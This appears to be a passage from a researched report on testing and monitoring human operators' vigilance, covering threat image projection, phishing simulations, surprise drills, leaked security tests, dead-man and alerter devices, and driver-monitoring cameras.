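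A visit brought someone of higher rank into the booth, interrupted a monotonous task and supplied a little feedback. Feedback on every signal had made no significant difference in the same series of experiments, so a few comments are unlikely to explain the result. The interruption may have helped, since ten-minute rests kept detection high in another of the experiments. But the most natural explanation is that trainees watched the lamps because a senior soldier might notice if they didn't.

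An operator facing an unannounced catch trial has no visitor to react to. Knowing that a test could come at any time might have the same effect as a visit, or the effect might fade when tests are rare and misses have no consequences. To find out, a researcher could tell one group that some events will be planted, tell another nothing, and plant none in either, so that any difference between the groups would come only from what they were told.

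Bergum and Lehr's experiment with payment is a reason to be cautious about rewarding high scores. Some trainees received 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. They did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes, but no better for the remaining 40 minutes. In a later session without payment, they did significantly worse than the others after the first half hour. Airports that reward high TIP scores could have the same problem if they later stopped paying.

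### Evidence from airports

The direct evidence that TIP improves the detection of real threats is weak. At the European airport, screeners with higher TIP scores also passed more covert tests, but the same people would tend to do well on both even if TIP had never made anyone more attentive. The airport's average TIP score also rose, but the rise has several possible explanations.

The tests that the FAA planned before and after two weeks of TIP came closer to measuring whether TIP makes screeners more attentive, but a new screener would probably improve in two weeks of ordinary work too. A convincing study would randomly assign some screeners to work without TIP and compare the two groups on covert tests.

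Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that TIP raises the share of covert tests that screeners pass from 79 to 84 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 940 tests in each group, or about 1,900 in total. That many tests would take more than six years at the European airport's rate. Several airports would have to work together, and some would have to switch TIP off for part of their staff.

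There is also little reason to expect all of the benefit to extend to threats unlike those in the library. In tests by Sterchi and colleagues, professional screeners were much better at finding items they knew from training than new ones. Learning to recognize the roughly 250 objects in a TIP library may therefore help screeners very little when a bomb looks different from all of them. The artificial-signal experiments also support this, because the clearest gains came from signals identical to the real ones.

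A gain from searching more carefully should carry over to unfamiliar objects better than a gain from learning to recognize particular objects, because a screener who searches the whole image could notice anything in it. The best test would therefore compare how well screeners detect familiar and unfamiliar objects, with and without TIP. If TIP helped only with familiar objects, it would be working mainly as recognition training.

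Most of the evidence on what happens after catch trials stop comes from single sessions. The newly trained screeners still did better in the block after their burst of practice, but that block followed immediately. Reece describes experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which people practiced with signals in either 18 or 2 percent of the items. Those who had practiced with frequent signals caught more in the next session. But detection fell most steeply during that session among people whose signal frequency had changed, including those who went from frequent signals to rare ones. This suggests that expectations adjust quickly, and that an employer who ends a program of catch trials may not keep its benefits for long.

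### Simulated phishing

Employers run catch trials on a much larger scale with email. Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a dangerous link, so employers send staff harmless imitations and record who falls for them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received ten rounds of simulated phishing over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked on a simulated phishing link, or to a control group that received no training.

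The training made very little difference. Employees assigned to training had a failure rate about 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with.

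The trial tested only the lesson that followed a mistake, because the control group received the same simulated emails. It could not show whether the emails, or knowing that the employer sends them, made anyone more cautious. The difficulty of the test affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

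Reading email differs from monitoring a machine in ways that limit the comparison. Employees open their email to get other work done, and checking for phishing is at most a small part of the job. Real phishing is also fairly common, so people don't need simulated messages to know that it exists. Finally, employees fail a phishing test only by clicking, so someone who never opens a message gets a perfect score, whereas an operator who ignores a failing machine gets the worst possible score.

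TIP should hold people's attention better than the phishing lessons did, because its message appears during the task and the screener has to deal with the bag before moving on. Still, the phishing trial is a reason not to assume that people learn from feedback just because they receive it.

### Training with deliberate failures

Employers can also plant failures during training. This gives people direct experience of automation errors without the danger of making a real machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested the idea with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to handle them. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training.

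The experimenters measured how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked less than they needed to, but those who had experienced failures checked more. This is stronger evidence of attention than a hit rate because it measures checking directly. People who later followed a false recommendation had also tended to check little. But with only 24 participants, the experiment provided much weaker evidence about whether the training prevented such errors than about whether it increased checking.

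The kind of failure seems to matter. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar system. The automation always worked for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for a third. A week later, all three groups worked with automation that made both kinds of error.

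People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Learning that the automation could miss a fault apparently did not make them doubt the diagnoses it gave. The groups also differed in how much they trusted the automation after training, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. Training should therefore include each kind of failure that operators may meet at work, and operators probably need to repeat it from time to time.

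## Risks of testing operators without warning

To find out whether people stay attentive, an employer has to test them when they do not expect it. Someone who knows that a test will come at ten o'clock will be watching then, so the result shows only what that person can do when ready. But surprise tests can themselves cause accidents and confusion, and they lose their value if operators hear about them beforehand.

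### A drill that became a missile alert

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried an official but false warning that a ballistic missile was about to hit the islands. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert during an unannounced drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. That month, Oliveira (2018) reported on the incident for the state in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, and Wiley (2018) did so for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

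The midnight shift had already run the drill once that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to repeat it during the 8 a.m. shift change, because responding properly would be difficult then. She told the incoming supervisor, who thought she meant to drill only the outgoing officers and so was not in position to oversee the incoming ones. She then phoned the watch center, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill".

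The other officers who heard the call understood that it was an exercise. The one at the alert terminal said in a written statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". During drills, the staff simulated most of the steps on their checklist, such as sounding the sirens, but actually used the alert software. They were supposed to choose a test message, which would go no further than a federal gateway. The live alert was in the same menu, and the software showed the same prompt for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer chose the live alert and clicked yes.

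If the Hawaii officer believed what he said he heard, he did his job by warning the public within about two minutes of the call. His mistake was failing to recognize a drill. Threat image projection (TIP) avoids this problem because a screener presses the same button for a fake gun as for a real one. In Hawaii, a drill and an attack required different responses, so the exercise was safe only if every officer realized at once that it was an exercise.

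Wiley states that the recording departed from the agency's drill script by including language meant for a real alert, but Yoshioka (2018), in *False Missile Alert Investigation Released, Miyagi Resigns*, quotes Oliveira as saying that the staff had practiced with this wording 26 times. Even if Oliveira is right, 26 drills without a false alert were weak evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for perfect scores, the true risk could still have been up to about 11 percent per drill.

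Wiley also criticized the number of unannounced drills, which he called atypical. Other emergency agencies usually scheduled their drills and kept unannounced ones for special circumstances. Advance notice to the officer would almost certainly have prevented the false alert. So would a separate practice system, while keeping the drill a surprise. Oliveira found that the agency had run three unannounced exercises in December with a written plan and an evaluation guide, while individual shifts ran their own drills without such controls.

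Most of the remedies still allow surprise drills. The agency decided to tell supervisors about every drill in advance and to require two officers to approve every alert and test. It also prepared a correction message, which it had lacked in January. Oliveira recommended using a practice computer for drills and not holding them at shift changes. The FCC's final report in April advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in practice messages, according to AP's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

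### When a real event looks like a test

At 8:37 a.m. on September 11, 2001, the FAA's Boston air traffic control center phoned the military unit responsible for air defense in the northeastern United States. The caller reported a hijacked aircraft heading for New York and asked for fighter jets. According to the 9/11 Commission, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller replied that it was not an exercise or a test, and the unit ordered two fighters to battle stations.

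The question was reasonable, because the North American air defense command, NORAD, had scheduled a large exercise that day simulating a bomber attack. It also seems to have done little harm. General Ralph Eberhart of NORAD testified that it took about 30 seconds to adjust to the real situation. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because it brought in extra staff. In oredigger61's *9-11*, a former member of the commission's staff writes that the first call settled the matter in seconds.

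Doubt cost little in this case because someone on the line knew the answer. An operator looking at a screen may have nobody to ask, and where tests are frequent, the doubt is usually justified. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a real weapon (an invented figure), and that TIP adds a fake one to 2.9 percent of bags, as at the European airport described earlier. In a million bags there will be one real weapon and 29,000 fakes. If screeners detect both kinds equally well, the share of detected weapons that are real is

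$$\frac{1}{1 + 29{,}000},$$

or about 0.003 percent. A screener at that airport handles about 24,000 bags a year and would meet a real weapon about once in 42 years.

A screener who sees a gun and thinks "that's probably a fake" is therefore right, and training cannot change that. The screener has to respond the same way regardless. TIP enforces this by requiring the screener to report the object before learning whether it was planted. If it was not, staff must treat it as dangerous until a search shows otherwise.

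Operators should learn whether an event was a test only after they start responding, but before the response does any damage. If they could ask first, they would ask every time, and the test would no longer measure whether they respond. In a control room with planted readings, this would require a tester who knows the schedule, watches throughout the test and can stop the operator in time. Unless the tester tells them otherwise, operators should carry on as if the event were real.

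### Leaked tests at a nuclear weapons plant

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards defended the site against mock attackers in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. When they won all four, the site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry.

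Two members of the guard force had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). They denied that this had affected their actions. But the inspectors watched the same simulations and found that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the test results were tainted and unreliable.

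The exercise was supposed to provide realistic data for the site's security plan. Anyone who trusted the result would have concluded that the simulations were too pessimistic, and might have left two real weaknesses unfixed. The leak came to light because the manager could compare the result with a prediction. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the leak would probably have gone unnoticed.

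The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, and kept extra armed guards on standby. Participants wore laser equipment that registered simulated gunshots, and some guards had reportedly disabled theirs by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

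The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm or refute them. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on secret information. They said the company concentrated its training on the most vulnerable areas, which the tests also targeted, so a guard could have mistaken ordinary preparation for a leak. That could explain how guards knew the likely building, but not the claim that, about three weeks before one exercise, managers told them the exact number of attackers and the location of a diversion.

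Wackenhut had a conflict of interest because it helped plan the tests, supplied the guards who took them and received a fee that depended partly on an evaluation of its performance. The inspectors asked the Energy Department to consider whether one contractor should both plan a test and take part in it, and to add safeguards against leaks. Wackenhut had already changed its procedures to stop the use of standby guards, by recording where the guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise with them in those places.

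Leaks can also happen without an elaborate plan. After a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the department inspected the guard force again, partly by testing the guards' knowledge. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) examined how the test materials leaked. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had sent a test by encrypted email to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid" and told investigators that they had not noticed the heading "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The investigators doubted that no one had meant to cheat but could not prove that anyone had. The email had not told the recipient to keep the test secret.

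Threat image projection is less exposed to this kind of leak, because the software chooses bags at random and nobody has a schedule to pass on. A covert test at an airport needs an auditor, an item and a plan, so several people know about it beforehand. Information can also leak after testing begins. Guards at Y-12 said that after the first of the four attacks, people in the lower ranks told each other the order of the other three. An airport should therefore give the most weight to the first test of each visit.

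A run of unusually good results is another warning sign. A checkpoint that normally passes 79 percent of covert tests has about a 1 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. Such a run will occasionally happen by luck at an airport with many checkpoints, so it justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

### Rewards, penalties and blame

Individual operators can also have a lot at stake. Many airports under EU rules send screeners with low TIP scores to remedial training, and some add rewards or penalties. Judging one person fairly takes many trials, often more than an airport has collected, and repeated checks increase the risk of error.

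The screener in the earlier example detects 85 percent of fakes, needs a score of at least 80 percent to pass, and is scored on 100 trials each half-year. The chance of failing in any one period is about 7 percent. Over ten periods, or five years, the chance of failing at least once rises to about 52 percent, so an airport that dismissed people after one low score would lose about half of its screeners at this level in that time.

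If the employer requires a second low score on a fresh set of 100 trials, this screener has only about a 0.5 percent chance of failing both sets, while a screener who detects only 75 percent still fails both about 72 percent of the time. The employer can offer some extra training after the first low score, since it does little harm even if that score was bad luck.

Penalties also encourage screeners to flag more bags. TIP usually counts misses but not false alarms, so this is the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

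Fear of punishment may also make it harder to learn why someone failed. The Hawaii agency dismissed the officer who sent the alert. Oliveira reports that colleagues had been concerned about him for over 10 years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so in January Wiley could not judge whether he had believed the attack was real or had meant to send a test and chosen the wrong message. A clearer recording would help with the first mistake and a better menu with the second. His reasons for refusing are unknown, but people who may lose their jobs have little to gain by explaining their mistakes.

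Feedback without blame can keep operators willing to talk about their misses. A supervisor tells the operator about the miss in private, asks what happened and checks whether the equipment or workload contributed. However, people may stop caring about tests that have no consequences. The visits by senior soldiers described in the previous section greatly improved detection, which suggests that being noticed may be enough. But the trainees may also have worried that a lieutenant colonel could punish them, so the experiment does not show that penalties are unnecessary.

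Deliberate neglect differs from a lapse, and an employer would have good reason to discipline someone for it. The driver in the Tempe crash, for example, was streaming a television show. A missed catch trial cannot show whether the person was watching television or checking another instrument, so the employer needs other evidence, such as video, before treating a miss as misconduct.

### What staff should know in advance

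Employers can tell staff that tests occur without telling them when. Staff should also know what kinds of events the employer plants, who sees the results and what happens after a low score. Disclosing this does little to weaken the test if the timing is random. Operators who cannot tell a test from a real event have to treat both alike, so their scores still reflect how they respond to real events while the program is running.

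Announcing the time and content of a test is much more damaging. If the allegations about Y-12 are true, advance information let managers bring in better guards, place trucks as cover and rehearse the defense of one building. The test would then have measured how well the site could defend itself with three weeks' notice, which real attackers would not give. Scheduled drills are still useful for teaching a procedure or checking that people know it, but they cannot show whether a tired crew would follow it during a shift change at eight in the morning, the situation the supervisor in Hawaii wanted to practice.

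Employers can tell staff about testing more easily than they can get their free consent. Employees who must accept testing to keep their jobs have not agreed to it very freely, so employers have reason to involve them in setting the rules and to let them challenge their scores. People outside the organization have usually not agreed to the test at all. Hawaii's residents did not know that the agency was running a drill, yet for 38 minutes many of them had reason to think they were about to die. If a wrong response could reach the public, the employer should run the test on a closed system or warn the operators beforehand.

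## Checks that require the operator to respond

In many jobs, there is no safe way to stage a realistic failure. A vigilance device requires the operator to respond at intervals, so it needs no staged failure and can run throughout every shift.

### Pedals, buttons and steering wheels

The traditional safeguard on trains is the dead-man control, a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in place. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. But anything heavy enough can hold a pedal down, including a dead body, as Peter, Fuchs and colleagues pointed out in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983).

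The SIFA, a German device, requires the driver to release its pedal briefly from time to time. The table gives its timings and those of three other devices.

| Device | What the operator does | First warning | If there is still no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFA | Releases a pedal or button | Lamp after 30 seconds | Horn at 32.5 seconds, emergency brakes at 35 |
| US locomotive alerter, at 60 mph | Uses a control or presses a reset button | Alarm after about 40 seconds, with a light at least 5 seconds earlier on newer locomotives | Power cut and brakes applied |
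| Ship's bridge watch alarm | Presses a reset button | Flashing light after 3 to 12 minutes | Alarm on the bridge 15 seconds later, for the captain or a backup officer after another 15, and for other crew after another 90 |
| Lane-keeping system in a car | Holds the steering wheel | Visual warning within 15 seconds | Sound within 30 seconds, and steering assistance off at most 30 seconds after that |

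Releasing the SIFA pedal early starts a new cycle, so a driver who does this often enough never sees the lamp. Keeping the pedal released for more than 5 seconds stops the train, so the SIFA still works as a dead-man control.

The alerter accepts ordinary driving as a response. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that the reset button is there because engineers on long routes often have no reason to touch the controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the time allowed in seconds, give or take 10, is

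$$T = \frac{2400}{v},$$

where $v$ is the speed in miles per hour. A train covers two thirds of a mile in that time at any speed. Below 20 mph, the interval is 110 to 130 seconds.

A ship has no brakes, so if the officer on watch stops responding, an alarm calls for help. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, set the timings in its *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). At the slowest setting, the captain hears the alarm 12.5 minutes after the officer's last response, and a ship at 15 knots travels just over 3 nautical miles in that time. Under the standard, holding the button down does not delay the alarm, and the officer can reset it only from places on the bridge with a proper view. A draft revision of the technical standard for this equipment, the IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still refers to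 the 2002 requirements.

The car timings are the limits in UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. Many cars detect a driver's hands by measuring torque, the slight twisting force they put on the wheel. A driver who is watching the road may therefore get a warning if their grip is very light, while a driver reading a phone may avoid one by tugging at the wheel.

### What a response proves

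In a catch trial, the operator has to notice that something in the system is wrong. A vigilance device instead prompts the operator to respond, and the right response is the same whatever the system is doing. Passing this check shows that the operator can respond, but not that they understand the situation.

The watch officers of the *Royal Majesty* would probably have responded to a watch alarm on time, because pressing a button every few minutes would not have required them to check the ship's position.

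Answering a prompt is weak evidence that an operator is paying attention, though missing one can be strong evidence of a problem. Suppose that one operator in five is inattentive, and that inattentive operators answer 98 percent of prompts while attentive ones answer 99.9 percent. One answered prompt lowers the chance that the operator is inattentive from 20 percent to 19.7 percent, while one missed prompt raises it to 83 percent. If inattentive operators catch half of the failures planted to test them and attentive ones catch 95 percent, a single catch lowers the chance from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

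More answered prompts add little if the operator answers all of them out of habit.

None of this is a defect if the device only has to stop a train when the driver collapses. But according to Peter and colleagues, the German Federal Railway regarded correct operation of the SIFA as a guarantee that drivers were alert and ready for crucial tasks.

### Answering while half asleep

Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 German train drivers, who said that deep sleep was rare at work but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers who had their eyes closed, were nodding off or were even snoring, but still operated the SIFA vigilance device a few times before the horn sounded.

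Drivers said using the device became instinctive after a couple of days and second nature after several months. Most released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before any warning. A driver who released it every 15 seconds would do so 1,920 times in an eight-hour shift.

The researchers recorded the brain waves of participants working a SIFA pedal in a dark, silent room. The participants kept their eyes closed and had nothing else to do. One person's recording showed phases of very low alertness, down to light sleep, but this person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never set off a warning.

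The recordings suggest that people managed this by waking just enough to press the pedal. Their brain activity rose shortly before a release and often sank back for several seconds between releases. Peter and colleagues thought that people in such a low state would be extremely unlikely to react adequately to anything unexpected. They inferred this from the brain waves, as the experiment included no unexpected events.

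These were sample recordings, and a dark room with no train to drive makes people unusually sleepy. But results from real vehicles were similar. In night drives on monotonous roads, people with no SIFA training operated a simulated device satisfactorily even while their driving got markedly worse. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977) found, using laboratory and field data, that train drivers develop a rhythm that lets them meet the device's requirements even at low levels of alertness.

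American investigators have also worried that engineers can reset alerters while dozing. After two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, the NTSB called for research into the best design for an alerter. By 1997, the Federal Railroad Administration had begun work on a modification to prevent such resets. The contractor then withdrew because systems that keep trains apart automatically were arriving, and it saw no market for the technology.

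In a more recent simulator study, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) tested whether engineers become less responsive to alerts that sound very often, and did not observe this in a small number of participants. However, a study of missed or slow responses would not detect automatic responding, because an engineer who presses the button by reflex is as responsive as the device requires.

### The Waterfall accident

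Some operators defeat a device without responding, sometimes unintentionally. On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney left the station at Waterfall, kept accelerating and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. The official inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to a summary at Research Data Australia.

The train had a dead-man pedal, which the driver had to hold in a middle position. Pressing too hard or too lightly applied the brakes. But after the driver collapsed, the weight of his legs held the pedal in that position.

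The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigation, *Waterfall*, found that setting the pedal on the trains it tested took a push equal to the weight of about 9 to 10 kg, but holding it there took only about 4 to 5.5 kg. In a simulator, volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious, and their legs alone could hold the pedal in place.

An instructor had reported the same flaw in 1988. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, then said in 1991 that the problem was theoretically possible for someone who weighed more than 115 kg. The driver weighed about 118 kg. Railway Gazette reports that three later safety reviews confirmed that a driver could also keep the pedal down by wedging a foot under a heater, and that the railway filed the reviews and forgot them.

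Some people had apparently defeated the pedal deliberately. Investigators looked under the driver's desk in a random sample of 29 other cars and found wear marks in every one, consistent with someone repeatedly wedging a flagstick between the desk and the pedal. The marks don't show how many drivers did this, because maintenance workers may have used flagsticks in the same way. Investigators also heard of drivers using elastic bands and bags on the hand control. Drivers had some reason to want relief from the pedal, as they complained that the system caused strain injuries. German drivers also blamed the SIFA for aching legs and backs.

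The train had no vigilance device. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the train reaching the signal near the curve, and a study for the inquiry concluded that a device like the one on the state's intercity trains would have braked the train in time. The government ordered vigilance devices for the whole fleet. But the Ministry warned that a train elsewhere could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest device finished its cycle, so a vigilance device can't fully replace a dead-man control. Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB, also doubted that such devices would work as well on busy city lines.

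### Devices that reset themselves or stay off

On August 17, 2014, at about 2:28 a.m., two freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. The southbound train had passed a stop signal. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's preliminary findings, its engineer had switched on an automatic horn, which repeatedly sounded the signal for road crossings for about four minutes and stopped less than a minute before the crash.

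Tests on a similar locomotive showed that every blast of the automatic horn reset the alerter as if the engineer had acted, although only the first blast required any action. Without those resets, the alarm could have sounded twice while the horn was running. Investigators could not tell whether the alarms would have prevented the crash, and the engineer may also have been resetting the alerter by hand. The flaw affected 40 locomotives, which the railroad has since modified. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* reports the NTSB's broader finding that alerters accept inputs that do not necessarily show the engineer is still engaged.

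Ship crews can leave the watch alarm off. In February 2015, the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed near Kilchoan, Scotland. British investigators found that the officer on watch had been drinking and that nobody had switched on the alarm. The IMO standard calls for tamper-proof equipment and lets only the captain choose the operating mode, but "off" is one of the modes. Another is automatic, in which the alarm runs only while the autopilot is steering. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, reports that the IMO has since advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

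A small weight attached to the steering wheel can fool a car's check for the driver's hands, but drivers can also get around the check without one. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been steering for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver had kept the system running by responding briefly to its warnings.

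### Radio checks for guards

Employers also check on guards with timed radio calls, in which a supervisor calls each post and the guard has to reply. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania used such calls in 2007, when its guards came from Wackenhut, the contractor involved in the Y-12 tests.

That March, a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards there were sleeping on duty. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he said they napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, depending on how often supervisors called. They woke for a radio check and went back to sleep, or a colleague woke them so they could answer.

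The NRC asked the plant's owner, Exelon, to investigate, but left out the detail about guards waking each other for the calls. Exelon replied that it had found no problem and listed its safeguards, including random radio checks, a rule that guards get up and walk around about every 15 minutes, and at least two supervisor visits per 12-hour shift. An NRC inspector considered the random calls the only practical way, short of surveillance, to catch an inattentive guard. In August, the agency closed the case as unsubstantiated.

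In September, a television station obtained video that a guard had secretly filmed. It showed 10 inattentive guards, all from the same team, on four occasions between March and August. NRC investigators confirmed the video was genuine. The guards were in the "ready room", where they could read, eat or relax but had to be ready to respond. The room was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside, so supervisors could not make unannounced checks.

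The video proves that guards were inattentive in the ready room, which makes the claim that guards in the watchtowers slept between calls more believable but does not prove it. Interviews were a poor alternative to the camera. Exelon's investigators spoke to nine guards, none of them from the team in the video, and when NRC staff later questioned that team, its members still denied knowing of any inattentive colleagues.

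In December 2007, the NRC sent US nuclear plants a bulletin, *Security Officer Attentiveness*, giving them 60 days to explain how they prevented and detected inattention among guards, especially when guards helped each other hide it. The NRC asked about radio checks, rotation between posts, noise and temperature, supervision, video surveillance, and how staff could report colleagues without fear of retaliation. The bulletin did not require any particular check. NRC staff had to ask for more information after reading the first replies, according to *Closeout of Security Bulletin 2007-01*, the agency's template for its final letters.

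Random calls make naps harder to plan. If calls come at random, every 30 minutes on average, a guard who lies down for 10 minutes has about a 28 percent chance of getting one during the nap. With a fixed timetable, the guard could nap between calls. But a call reveals the nap only if the guard fails to answer, and a loud radio or a helpful colleague makes that unlikely. The supervisor would learn more by asking a question that requires someone to look outside, such as which vehicles are at the gate, although a colleague who is awake could answer that too.

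### Timing the response

A vigilance device records only whether a response came in time. Researchers can learn more by measuring how long it took.

The detection response task, which the international standard ISO 17488 defines for research on drivers, tests a person's attention while they do another task. At random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, a small light comes on or a vibrator buzzes against the skin, and the participant presses a switch attached to a finger. The equipment times each response and counts a miss if there is none within 2.5 seconds. Slower responses and more misses suggest that the other task is leaving less attention free.

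This measure is fairly precise because it uses many quick trials. Suppose one person's response times have a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. Four minutes of testing gives about 60 responses, enough to estimate the person's average to within about 38 milliseconds. Ordinary work would rarely have room for even one catch trial in that time.

The task measures how much attention is free, but not where the rest goes. A driver may respond slowly because they are talking on the phone or because they are driving carefully through a difficult junction. A daydreaming operator whose machine needs no input might respond quickly to every buzz, so fast responses don't show an employer that someone is monitoring the machine. The task is most useful for comparing two versions of a job, for example to see how much attention a new display takes up.

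The psychomotor vigilance task measures sleepiness. For about 10 minutes, a person presses a button as quickly as possible each time a light or a running counter appears, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Researchers usually count a response that takes half a second or more as a lapse. Sleep-deprived people respond more slowly on average and have more lapses. The test is simple enough that practice makes little difference, so people can take it repeatedly.

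But a person can't do this test properly while monitoring anything else, so employers would have to give it before a shift or during a break. It then measures how alert someone is when trying hard for 10 minutes. Motivation can also hide sleepiness. Horne and Pettitt found in 1985 that strong incentives could offset the effects of up to 36 hours without sleep. Although a slow result is a good reason to ask whether someone is tired, employers can't tell from a fast one whether that person will watch the machine later. The operator in the Tempe crash, whom the NTSB did not consider fatigued, might well have passed such a test before her shift.

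### Making a check harder to answer without thinking

Peter and colleagues argued that the SIFA does not test vigilance because its signals come at regular intervals and nobody could fail to notice the horn. Random timing solves only the first problem, and only if drivers cannot reset the timer by responding early. If a device picked a random deadline between 20 and 40 seconds after each response, a driver who pressed every 15 seconds would still never see a warning.

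Random timing would matter only if the device ignored presses made before its signal, so that the driver could not stay ahead of it by pressing in a steady rhythm. Even then, a loud signal would wake a dozing driver for long enough to press the button. This is good for safety, but the press would not show that the driver had been awake before the signal. A faint signal would test attention better, but it would also cause more false alarms, because alert drivers who were busy with something important could miss it.

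Another option is to ask the operator a question about the current state of the task, such as the speed limit on this stretch of track, so that pressing a button by reflex is not enough to pass. An operator who picks at random from four answers has a 25 percent chance of being right, and about a 0.1 percent chance of getting five questions right in a row.

An operator can still look up the answer when the question appears, so a correct answer may show only that they know where to look. Psychologists who study situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, avoid this in simulators by freezing the task, blanking the screens and then asking questions. This can't be done on a moving train, but a device could ask about something that has already passed, such as the color of the last signal. A wrong answer wouldn't prove inattention, because an alert driver may respond correctly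 to a signal and then forget it. Questions also take time and attention away from the job, and operators may learn to watch only what the device asks about.

Direct evidence on such checks is scarce. In the thesis *Trust in automation and the consequences of reliance on monitoring checks*, Cotter (2023) varied both the reliability of an automated system and the checks built into it to keep users attentive. Cotter describes the thesis as among the first studies of how such checks affect people, and the findings as mixed. The title suggests that people may come to rely on the checks and stop looking at the system until prompted.

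An experiment could settle much of this by prompting one group of operators to press a button at regular intervals, a second to press it at random times, and a third to answer a question about the task, while a fourth group gets no check. The experimenters would then plant a failure not mentioned in any of the checks and compare how many people in each group caught it. Counting answered prompts would not be enough, because a half-asleep train driver can answer those too. The Federal Railroad Administration has sponsored work on cameras and sensors for locomotive cabs that monitor the engineer without requiring a response.

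## Cameras, eye tracking and other measures of the operator's state

A camera can record an operator's face for a whole shift without interrupting the work. This is now routine in cars because the EU requires new models to warn drivers who look away for too long, and carmakers mostly use cameras to detect this. The camera measures where the eyes point and how far open they are, and the system has to infer from those measurements whether the driver is distracted or drowsy.

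### From an image to a warning

A typical camera sits on the steering column or above the dashboard and lights the face with infrared, which works at night and doesn't dazzle the driver. Software locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and uses their positions to calculate which way the head is turned. It then estimates the direction of gaze from the pupils and projects it onto a map of the car's interior to determine whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or a phone.

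A camera that tracked only the head would miss a driver who faces forward but looks down to read a phone. In a draft test protocol, Euro NCAP (2024), the European car-safety rating program, calls looking away mainly by turning the head an "owl" movement. Engineers call looking away mainly by moving the eyes a "lizard" movement. Lizard movements are harder to detect because the software has to find the pupils, which sunglasses or drooping eyelids can hide. An error of 5 degrees in the gaze estimate shifts the estimated gaze point by about 6 cm on a surface 70 cm away. The system could then mistake one control for its neighbor, but not the driver's lap for the road.

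Drivers often look down for good reasons, such as checking their speed, so the software also needs a limit on how long they can look down. A shorter limit catches more distraction but produces more false alarms, the same trade-off as with a screener's response criterion.

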